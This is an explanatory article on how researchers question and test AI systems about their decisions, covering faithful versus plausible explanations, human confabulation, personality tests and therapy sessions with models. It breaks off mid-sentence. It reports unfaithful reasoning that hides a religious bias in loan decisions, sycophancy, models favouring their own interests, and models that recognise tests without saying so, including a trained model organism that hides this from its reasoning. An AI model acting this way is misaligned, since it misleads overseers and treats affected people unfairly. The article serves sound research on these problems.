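# Asking AI Systems to Explain Their Decisions: Methods, Limits and the Idea of a Digital Psychologist

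## What it means to ask an AI system why

A digital psychologist would be a person or program that questions and tests an AI system to find out why it behaves as it does. The phrase describes a task rather than an established profession. The task arises mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because anyone can ask them a question in ordinary language, including "why?", and get a fluent reply. A fluent explanation may still be wrong, so much of the research on the subject consists of ways to check it, through experiments on a model's behaviour, inspection of its internal workings, and searches through the texts it learned from.

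In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and write out their reasoning before each decision. One pair of applications differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, but its written reasoning did not cite religion in either case. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, and the same ratio as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the approval.

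Suppose the rejected applicant asks why. She may want to know which part of her application made the difference. Someone can find out without examining the model's internals, by changing one part at a time and checking whether the decision changes. A different decision on a single pair of applications is weak evidence, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore counted the changes in each direction over the whole set, which should be roughly equal if religion had no effect. Instead, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Where the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses. These results show a tendency across many applications. To learn whether religion changed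 the decision on her own, she would need someone to run both versions of it many times.

An engineer who asks why is more likely to want the computation that led to the answer. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, illustrates how much this can differ from the applicant's question. The researchers allowed the model only two replies, A for approve and B for deny, and recorded the score that the model computed for each. The higher score determines the decision, and the gap between the scores measures how close it was. A count of approvals would miss the difference between an applicant approved by a wide margin and one approved by a narrow margin. But even the gap describes only the last step of the calculation and doesn't show what happened before it.

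Asking why can also mean asking which of the texts the model learned from shaped its treatment of religion or debt. Whether the model itself can report any of this is a separate issue, but the applicant who types her question into a chat window has assumed that it can.

### Why there is no log to consult

A language model is a neural network, a large number of simple computing units connected in layers, trained to predict text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces an entire loan decision this way, including the reasons.

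Predicting the next token can involve a good deal of preparation. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, compares it in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* to a musician who plays one note at a time but has the coming bars in mind. He describes what his colleagues saw when a model had to continue a poem that began with a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Units that stand for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The plan shaped the line but did not appear in the text until the line's last word.

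A model computes its answers using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the settings of the connections between units, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while the model answers. The activations are the numbers the model computes as a particular text passes through its layers. A model that assesses loan applications uses the same weights for every applicant but computes new activations for each application.

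In pre-training, the model receives vast quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and for each stretch of text a procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher score. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use further examples and feedback to turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Neither pre-training nor post-training stores a fact or a rule in one place with a record of its source. A paragraph about mortgages changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next paragraph, on another subject, changes many of the same weights again. What the model has learned about lending is spread across these weights and mixed with everything else it has learned.

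David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who spent 20 years as a software engineer, told Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* that someone with inside knowledge of a conventional program can usually work out what it is doing. If a website drops in Google's search rankings, for example, someone at Google will have a good idea why. With current AI, he said, "there is no such understanding", even among the people who build it. Lindsey and his colleagues can record every unit in their models at every moment, as often as they like, but he says that even with this access they still do not really understand what goes on inside. The complete record consists of arithmetic and does not list reasons for a decision, such as an applicant's debt.

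When the applicant asks why, the model processes her question together with the earlier conversation, including its decision, and computes what text should come next. The internal states behind the decision may still be available, because the earlier text feeds into the new calculation. But the reply doesn't have to draw on them, and a reply based only on general knowledge of how loan officers talk would look the same.

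### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers have a pair of terms for this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that their field kept running two virtues of an explanation together, and asked for a clean separation. A plausible explanation convinces people. A faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The loan case has an example of each:

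- "The application fails because the debt-to-income ratio is too high" is plausible. Any loan officer might have written it, and it convinces whether or not the ratio decided the matter.
- "The decision changed because a sentence about religion changed" is faithful, at least as an account of the tendency that the experiment measured. As a ground for lending money it would persuade nobody.

The plausible sentence may be partly true. A heavy debt may have counted against the applicant in both versions, but it cannot explain the difference between them because it was the same in both. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for such cases by treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation a person can understand leaves out most of the computation, so a search for perfectly faithful explanations will find only counter-examples. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would prefer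 to know how far people can rely on a method for a given task or kind of input.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers who understood the model well enough to check the explanation against it would not need the explanation, so readers' approval shows only that it is plausible. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words did not affect any answer. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when someone acts on the explanation itself, and a plausible one may well be worse than none in that case. Their example is a judge who sees a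 model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

A proper check therefore has to interfere with something. Erasure, one of the methods Jacovi and Goldberg survey, deletes the words that an explanation picks out as decisive and tests whether the decision changes. Its weakness is that it assumes each part of the input contributes separately, an assumption they do not endorse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states more generally that a check must be able to refute the explanation. The paper cites earlier work on explanation methods that gave the same output even after researchers had replaced a model's weights with random numbers, which means those methods could not have been explaining the model. The paper is about a technique Anthropic uses to turn a model's activations into readable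 text. The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies there too, since a description of a model "deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but may still be unfaithful.

### Psychologists for machines

The idea that machines might need a psychologist is older than machines that can talk. Isaac Asimov introduced Susan Calvin in the short story "Liar!" in 1941. She is chief robopsychologist at a fictional manufacturer, US Robots and Mechanical Men, and many of the stories turn on a robot whose odd behaviour she has to account for. Her discipline, as Asimov describes it, mixes mathematical analysis with traditional psychology. (Some psychologists have since borrowed "robopsychology" for the study of how robots affect people, which is a different subject.)

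The name came back with chatbots. In February 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he liked to think of the prompt engineer, a person skilled in wording requests to a model, as "a kind of LLM (large language model) psychologist". Anand quotes the post in *The LLM Psychologist* and recalls wanting to be Susan Calvin when he was young. He began calling himself an LLM psychologist in August 2024, and admits that he announced the title in a talk for the applause. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, proposed a more scholarly programme, "machine psychology", in 2023. He told Scientific American that human minds, animal minds and language models are all black boxes, and that "psychology is well equipped to investigate black boxes." Researchers have since given language models many questionnaires and experiments designed for people.

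Lindsey leads a team at Anthropic called "model psych". He says that nobody really knows whether "psych" stands for psychology, psychiatry or psychic, and he places the team's work on the border between psychology and cognitive neuroscience. According to *Jack Lindsey*, a profile on the website of the research programme MATS, the team studies topics such as introspection, personas and representations of emotion, and monitors the internal activity of Anthropic's commercial models for signs of deception or awareness of being tested. In April 2026, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* reported that Anthropic had also given its model Claude Mythos 20 hours of psychiatry.

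These similar names describe different kinds of work. A prompt engineer wants a model to perform well and may not care why one wording succeeds where another fails. Hagendorff's programme studies models from the outside, through conversation and experiment. Lindsey's team reads a model's activations and can alter them to see what changes. Calvin's fictional job, which combines mathematics and interviews, comes closest to covering the whole task.

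### The argument from human opacity

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, argue in an article for Warwick Business School that it is worth interviewing AI systems about their decisions. A human brain has some 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, which neither its owner nor anyone else can inspect. People still get along by asking each other for reasons, testing the replies, requesting clarification and remembering what somebody said yesterday. Chater and Myers want to treat AI systems the same way, an approach they call "interactive explainability". An examiner would ask a model to justify its answer, ask what it would say if some assumption changed, check whether related replies are consistent, and confront it with its contradictions. Both consider the direct study of a network's internals valuable for safety and science,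 but doubt that it will be enough by itself, because a network's functions are not laid out in neat modules that a person could read.

They acknowledge that people have some reason to think another person's stated reasons bear on the real ones, because people share an evolutionary history and a type of brain, while a language model's justification may have no reliable connection with the computation behind its original answer. They answer this objection by arguing that human self-knowledge is poor too, and that human interactions work because people test justifications instead of taking them at face value.

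The evidence for poor self-knowledge goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they set out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the experimenters asked for reasons, no one mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

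A second study shows what reasons people give when they miss the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, among them "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Psychologists call this confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on its everyday forms, defines it as an answer given without access to the true one and without any intention to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people base such answers on common beliefs about causes, such as why anyone would choose a detergent. On this view, people are right when the real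 cause is conspicuous and is the sort of thing they regard as a cause, and wrong otherwise.

Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people can never report accurately, and they listed weaknesses in their own studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people's reports to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position for fear of looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is properly about the process of deciding. That may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who asked why, because they wanted to know the causes.

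Later studies found human self-knowledge to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with nine attributes for each option, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. Reported and real weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two housing studies and at 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People's reports of which mental shortcuts they had used were much less accurate. Other participants then saw all of a person's choices and earned money for guessing that person's weights correctly. Their guesses were less accurate than the person's own reports, which suggests that the choosers had privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves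 that an observer with the same evidence could not match.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. People expect the size of a home to matter when they choose one, but they do not think of the position of a pair of stockings as a reason to buy it. The sentence about religion in the loan application is like the position of the stockings, whereas the debt-to-income ratio is an expected reason, like the quality of the nylon. If models err as people do, their accounts will be least reliable for influences that a respectable explanation would leave out, which are the ones someone investigating a lender would most want to find. There is some reason to expect models to err this way, because pre-training exposes them to many human explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a system that learns to explain from human examples will give plausible explanations that are not guaranteed to be faithful.

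The comparison with people therefore supports testing an AI system's explanations, but not trusting them before they are tested, as people do with one another. Morris and colleagues have measured how far that trust is justified for some human choices. Good results in people do not predict how language models will perform, so the corresponding experiments on introspection have to be done on the models themselves. Chater and Myers also concede that a system may pass every conversational check and still be unreliable or be deceiving its examiner.

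Controlled experiments are much easier to run on a model than on a person. Nisbett and Wilson could not wipe a shopper's memory, rearrange the stockings and have her choose again. A model can receive the same loan application a thousand times, with one sentence altered, and carry nothing over from one run to the next. To find out whether the applicant's religion affected the decision, the examiner can delete the sentence that mentions it and run the application again. Cross-examination works less well on models. Hagendorff, Bau and the computer scientist Sam Bowman all told Scientific American that language models are more suggestible than people, and that their behaviour can change drastically with the phrasing of a question. A human witness who gives way under questioning may be conceding the truth, but when a model does so, the examiner has to find out whether the question alone produced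 the change.

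## Testing behaviour with psychological experiments

A psychological experiment on a language model is a more careful version of asking the same question in two ways. The examiner starts with a hypothesis about what affects an answer, for example that an applicant's name affects the loan decision. She writes two inputs that differ only in the name, runs each many times, and compares how often the model approves the loan. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the name made a difference. Outsiders can also use this method on commercial models whose weights are private.

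### One application under two names

Suppose the examiner submits one application from Claire Hughes and an otherwise identical one from Fatima Hughes, 200 times each, always in a new conversation. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The model approves Claire 124 times, or 62%, and Fatima 104 times, or 52%. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the examiner has to judge how much of it could be luck. The standard error measures how far such a difference typically strays from its true value by chance:

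√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the result, here from 0.3 to 19.7 points. The name probably mattered, but its effect could be almost zero or nearly twice what the examiner measured. If the name had no effect, about 4% of such experiments would produce a gap this large in either direction, so an examiner who tests 25 irrelevant details should expect about one false alarm. Running each version 2,000 times would narrow the interval to 7–13 points if the approval rates stayed the same.

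More runs don't solve every problem. All the runs concern a single application, and the model might treat another one differently, which is why Arcuschin and colleagues spread their test of religion over 2,500 applications. "Fatima" also differs from "Claire" in several ways, since it suggests a religion and perhaps a family history of migration. To find out which of these matters, the examiner needs more names, or a plain statement of the applicant's religion. Repeated runs are also useful only if the answers can vary. Developers control how much randomness goes into the choice of each token with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model gives much the same answer every time, so 200 runs reveal little more than one.

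### From children and animals to machines

Psychologists have long used such experiments to study infants and animals, who cannot explain themselves, and AI researchers adopted the method before AI systems could hold a conversation. In 2017 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, borrowed a test of how children learn words. Children who hear a made-up name for an object usually apply it to other objects of the same shape rather than the same colour. The team found that image-recognition networks also had a bias towards shape, but its strength varied widely between networks that classified images about equally well. In 2018 DeepMind released Psychlab, a simulated room where an AI agent takes visual tests from experimental psychology on a virtual screen. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field called "machine behaviour", which would borrow from ethology, the study of animal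 behaviour.

Hagendorff's machine psychology extends the approach to models that understand written instructions. According to *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a good experiment is one in which the model should do one thing if it has a certain ability or tendency and another if it lacks it. The experimenter then has to rule out other reasons for the expected behaviour, and much of the craft of experimental psychology is finding controls that do this. A missing behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may fail one version of a task and manage another, just as people who know arithmetic make mistakes in easy sums.

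The same paper sets out rules for sound experiments, several of which respond to mistakes in earlier work. Many researchers had given models well-known psychology tests word for word, although the models had probably seen the tests, and discussions of the answers, during training. Earlier language models made some of the same reasoning errors as people, and later ones mostly stopped making them, which may be because they reason better or because they had seen the tests before. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the structure of a classic test but writing new characters, wordings and actions. They also recommend using many versions of each task, because a small change of phrasing can change the output significantly, and shuffling the answer options, because models can favour whatever appears near the end of a prompt. Free-text replies have to be scored, often by another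 language model, so they advise checking whether the result depends on the scoring method.

An experiment that follows all these rules shows that something in the input affected the output, but not how. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, point out that different processes can produce the same outcome. For example, two negotiators might win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They also describe a robotics case where a further test distinguished two such processes. On the usual benchmarks for robot movement, a simple controller that produces a fixed rhythm competes well with controllers that learned to move by using their sensors. When experimenters add noise to the sensors, the learned controllers do much worse, while the simple one keeps working because it doesn't use the sensors.

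An examiner can use the same tactic on the loan model. The model may approve Fatima less often because her name makes it treat her income as less secure. If so, the gap should shrink once both applications state that the income comes from a permanent job. If the gap stays the same, the examiner can look for another explanation. The examiner may rule out many explanations this way, but is still inferring the model's process from its effects.

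### What a model reports about itself

Asking an AI system about its biases directly may not reveal them. In early 2023, Mahzarin Banaji, the Harvard psychologist who helped coin the term "implicit bias", and her student Tessa Charlesworth asked ChatGPT, "What are your implicit biases?" It replied, "I am a white male." When Banaji asked again a month later, ChatGPT answered that as a machine it had no biases except any it had inherited from its training data, and it mentioned some studies, including her own. *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes both exchanges and reports Banaji's interpretation that the biases had not changed, but the model had learned to cover them with a socially acceptable answer, as children do.

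She may be right, but two replies a month apart are too little evidence to tell. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, and even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on the same day. Neither reply was a measurement of bias. The exchange did give Banaji a reason to run experiments, which were more informative.

In one of them, she and her colleagues Steven Lehr and Mary Cipperman gave GPT, Gemini and Claude the names of two models and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked them to pair the words with the names. Each model consistently matched words such as "peace" and "love" with its own name, its company or its company's chief executive, and words such as "war" with a competitor. The preference disappeared when the team used the programming interface for software developers instead of the public website. The website version gave the model a line identifying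 which model it was. When the researchers added that line to the programming interface version, the preference came back. When they told a model that it was a different one, it favoured the name they had given it.

The added line makes this a controlled comparison, like the one between the two loan applications. A false statement about the models' identity was enough to redirect their preference, which rules out loyalty to the company that had built them as an explanation for the first result. The researchers say their results are not evidence of human-like sentience. They presented the work at a psychology conference in February 2026 and have submitted it for publication.

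Another of Banaji's projects shows how hard it is to trace a behaviour to its cause. Her group asked GPT-Image-1, an image generator, for a realistic image of a human 100 times, and nearly every picture was of a white man in his thirties with dark hair and dark eyes. Replacing "human" with "person" or "somebody" made no difference. Banaji argues that the training data cannot be the cause, because people of every kind appear there as humans, and that the bias must arise later, when the model produces the image. The experiment shows that the model has a very narrow default, but it cannot identify the cause, and Banaji acknowledges that she has no access to the data needed to do so.

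Personality questionnaires are a more systematic way of asking, and researchers have given many of them to language models. Most measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' answers predict their behaviour. They gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-control, then a set of tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, each model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards would earn points and bad ones would lose them. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, each model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

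Studies of people suggest that certain traits go with certain behaviours. People with more self-control, for example, take fewer risks. Among the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. When Han and colleagues instructed the models to adopt an agreeable personality, the models described themselves as far more agreeable, but this had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

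A model's self-description could be linked to its behaviour in ways not seen in human studies, so a mismatch with people does not prove that the description reveals nothing about behaviour. The small number of significant links in either direction is better evidence that the answers predict little. The largest models came closer to the human pattern, but only one, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, was clearly above chance. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

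### Whether the questionnaire measures anything

A psychological test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Scores on an extraversion questionnaire, for instance, should agree with other measures of extraversion, differ from measures of unrelated traits and be related to how sociably people behave. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a test of a language model has to meet this requirement at two levels, the observable behaviour and the mechanism that produces it. A model may answer like an extravert even if nothing inside it resembles human extraversion.

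*'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, describes how researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind addressed the first level with 18 models. They gave each model two personality questionnaires, one with 300 questions and a shorter one, under the same set of contextual prompts. They then checked whether a model's extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated more closely with each other than with its scores for the other four traits. Larger, post-trained models passed these checks, and their scores predicted their behaviour in other tasks. Small models and those without post-training answered inconsistently. The researchers could also use prompts to set each trait to any of nine levels, and the change showed in the social media posts the models wrote.

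This seems to contradict Han and colleagues, who found that an assigned personality hardly affected behaviour. The choice of task may explain much of the difference. A cheerful post is self-presentation, much like a questionnaire answer, and a model that can produce one can probably produce the other. To affect how a model turns over cards in a game, the assigned personality has to influence its decisions. The Cambridge results are good evidence that a large model can maintain a described character across several kinds of writing, but weaker evidence that the character will govern what it decides about a loan.

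Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, raise a more basic objection. A respondent may tend to choose high numbers, or low ones, whatever the question is. Questionnaires can detect this by including items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. Someone who really is anxious will agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas someone who likes high numbers will agree with both. Suppose the answers run from 1 to 5, F is the average answer to the worry items and R the average answer to the calm ones. Meyer and colleagues separate the two influences as follows:

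trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2

bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

In a made-up example, a person who answers 4 to the worry items and 2 to the calm ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only worry items, both would score 4 and appear equally anxious.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire, balanced between items that describe a trait and items that describe its opposite. They presented each item in a fresh conversation and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation between answers to the two kinds of item was −0.82 among people, as expected if the trait drives the answers. Among models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. Across the five traits, this bias accounted for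 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The commercial models, which were the most capable, were less biased than the other models but still more biased than people overall.

These figures undermine any claim, based on a higher questionnaire score, that one model is more anxious or more open than another, especially if the items are all worded in the same direction. They concern differences between models, so a particular model may still have some stable tendency. They are also compatible with the Cambridge finding, since a model may follow an instruction to act extraverted even if its answers without that instruction mostly reflect a tendency to choose certain numbers.

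### Models as patients

A therapist's open questions avoid this problem because the patient doesn't answer by picking a number on a scale. In late 2025, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg combined therapy sessions with questionnaires in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025). They told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and could trust the therapist, then asked about their early years, relationships and fears, using questions written for human clients. The sessions with each model took place over up to four weeks. The researchers then had the models answer more than 20 standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, autism and other conditions, still in the role of clients.

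Grok and Gemini produced detailed life stories in which training was the source of their troubles. Gemini compared its pre-training to waking in a room with a billion televisions on, and described the people whose feedback had shaped it as strict parents. Many questionnaire scores would have worried a clinician. In one condition, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 19 out of 21 on an anxiety scale, which counts as severe in a person. In another, it scored the maximum of 72 on a scale of trauma-related shame. Claude refused to play the client and turned the conversation back to the researchers' well-being.

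Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models' stories go beyond role-play, though they do not claim that the models suffer. Their reasons are that they had not suggested training was traumatic, that the same themes came back across dozens of questions, and that each model had its own version. Other explanations can account for most of this. A model trained on therapy blogs and trauma memoirs, as the researchers accept these were, can use information about its own training to construct a suitable past for a client. Later answers can also build on earlier ones in the same conversation, so some consistency is to be expected. The study did not have the same models play a different kind of client, such as a contented one, which might have shown how much the role contributed.

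Its most informative result is that scores changed with how the researchers presented the questionnaires. With one question at a time, ChatGPT in its extended-thinking mode scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety and the maximum of 80 on a scale of worry. When it received each questionnaire as a whole, it scored 0 and 16, the lowest possible result on both. ChatGPT and Grok often identified the complete questionnaires by name and gave answers that showed few or no symptoms. A diagnosis based on these scores therefore reflects the testing procedure at least as much as the model.

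Anthropic arranged a more cautious exercise, in which an outside psychiatrist assessed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 20 hours. It described the assessment in the model's system card, a technical document released with the model in April 2026. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which encourages patients to say whatever comes to mind and looks for hidden conflicts in what they say. The assessment took place in blocks of four to six hours, divided into half-hour sessions over several weeks, and Claude could see the text of earlier sessions only within the same block. The psychiatrist found a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with a good grasp of reality, exaggerated worry and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. Claude's main concerns were loneliness, the lack of continuity between its conversations and uncertainty about its identity.

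The psychiatrist also designed a test for comparing models, with 400 emotionally charged prompts intended to provoke psychological defences, such as denial or rationalisation, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies and found a defence in 2% of those from Mythos Preview, 4% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% of those from Claude Opus 4, an older model. This is good evidence that the newer models reply differently to such prompts. But a model from the same family did the scoring, and a developer can train a model to sound composed, so a low score may reflect a change in style.

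Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory, and notes that Claude has no life history in the usual sense and that the assessments' implications for real use are hard to predict. It still predicts, among other things, that Claude will probably evaluate its own behaviour and reasoning accurately even when it faces internal conflicts. The psychiatrist could form that idea from twenty hours of conversation but could not test it without an independent record of Claude's reasoning to compare with its accounts.

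The same system card reports work that does compare the model's words with its actions. Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, conducted 259 interviews with Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks its stated preferences only weakly predicted which ones it chose. For example, it said it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

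In another experiment, Anthropic had its models choose between a small benefit to a user, such as a few hours saved, and a change that might improve the model's own situation. When the researchers reworded the question and reordered the options, Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. Changing the framing had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own benefit 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when the questioner claimed to belong to Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90% when the prompt also included a statement that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. An interviewer who always introduced herself as a member of the welfare team could therefore get nearly the same answer to 30 wordings of the question without noticing that her introduction had helped produce it.

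### When the subject recognises the test

ChatGPT's spotless scores on the complete questionnaires are a case of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. This is a familiar problem with human subjects, but a model's training data often includes the test itself and articles on how researchers test AI systems. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of such recognition had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

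Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that this count can be misleading when it compared two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without being asked in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect check, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working.

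*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's figures and describes an attempt to study, under controlled conditions, models that recognise a test without saying so. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can check detection methods against it. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited examples taught the model to leave both the sign and any thoughts about testing out of its reasoning. A § in the final answer would then show that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

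When a prompt identified the trained model as one of the fictional models, it added the § to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 14.8% of its answers to ordinary conversations from real users. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing safety, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the prompt said this was an evaluation. Saying it was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every set of questions where the researchers tried this. They also tested several methods for detecting awareness of being evaluated from a model's activations, and none was reliable.

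The experiment shows that a model can recognise a test and act on that recognition while rarely mentioning it in its reasoning. It does not show that commercial models do this, because the researchers trained the behaviour into a single model and gave it an unusually visible signal. The model also responded mainly to prompts that looked like exam questions. It seldom produced the § when using software tools to carry out tasks, even if the prompt included a statement that it was being evaluated.

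Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes its behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding thoughts about testing to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. They also cite experiments in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of models with public weights. An examiner therefore cannot tell from a model's awareness of a test alone whether her results are distorted.

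If the model can recognise tests, the loan experiment could understate its bias or miss it entirely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in ordinary use the model approves Claire 10 percentage points more often than Fatima, but treats them equally whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test applications, the examiner will measure a gap of about 5 points. With 200 runs of each version, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so she will usually conclude that there is no clear effect. With 2,000 runs she will probably detect a gap, but measure it at about half its real size. If the model recognises every test, she will find no gap, however many runs she does. A result of no difference could therefore mean either that the model is fair or that it treats applicants equally only when it recognises a test.

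A gap that does appear is harder to dismiss, since the model showed it even under test conditions. But a model's awareness of being tested can also create a gap if one version looks more like a test than the other. A sentence about a minority religion, which has no obvious place in a loan application, may suggest a fairness test more strongly than a sentence about a majority religion. The model might then favour the minority applicant because it has recognised the test. This could explain Arcuschin and colleagues' result, although their figures do not distinguish it from other explanations.

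Examiners can reduce the problem by making tests look more like ordinary work. A lender can take real applications that the model has already handled, change one detail and resubmit them in the usual format. It can also tell the model in some runs that the application is a test and in others that it is not, and see whether the gap between the names changes. And it can look for the same gap in decisions the model made before the experiment. The experiment can't have influenced those decisions, but real applicants called Claire and Fatima will also differ in income, debt and much else, so the lender can't be sure that the name caused any gap it finds.

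## Asking a model for its reasons after it has answered

Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does simple tasks like this, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the findings. The model follows two routes at once, one that roughly estimates the total and one that works out the last digit exactly, and combines them to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

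The tracing method captures only part of a computation, even for a short prompt, so Claude might also do something like carrying that the researchers couldn't see. Even so, an explanation that mentions neither of the routes they did see is seriously incomplete. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which use the school method, but developed its own way of adding because no text showed it how to add in a single pass through a neural network.

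When a user asks a model for its reasons, the model predicts new text from a conversation that already contains its answer, "95". In the training data, questions like this one are very often followed by a description of the school method, so another model that had never added the two numbers could give the same explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any separate information about that process, so real introspection is unlikely. Experiments can test for real introspection by checking whether a model's explanations contain anything an outsider could not have guessed.

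### Predicting a model from its explanation

A loan applicant who asks why a model rejected her usually wants to know what counted against her. An explanation can get that right without describing the model's computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions, a property called simulatability. Many older tests give the model a misleading hint and check whether its explanation mentions following it, but newer models follow such hints less often, so those tests have little left to measure.

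One of the tasks that Mayne and colleagues used is to predict from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. The test has four steps:

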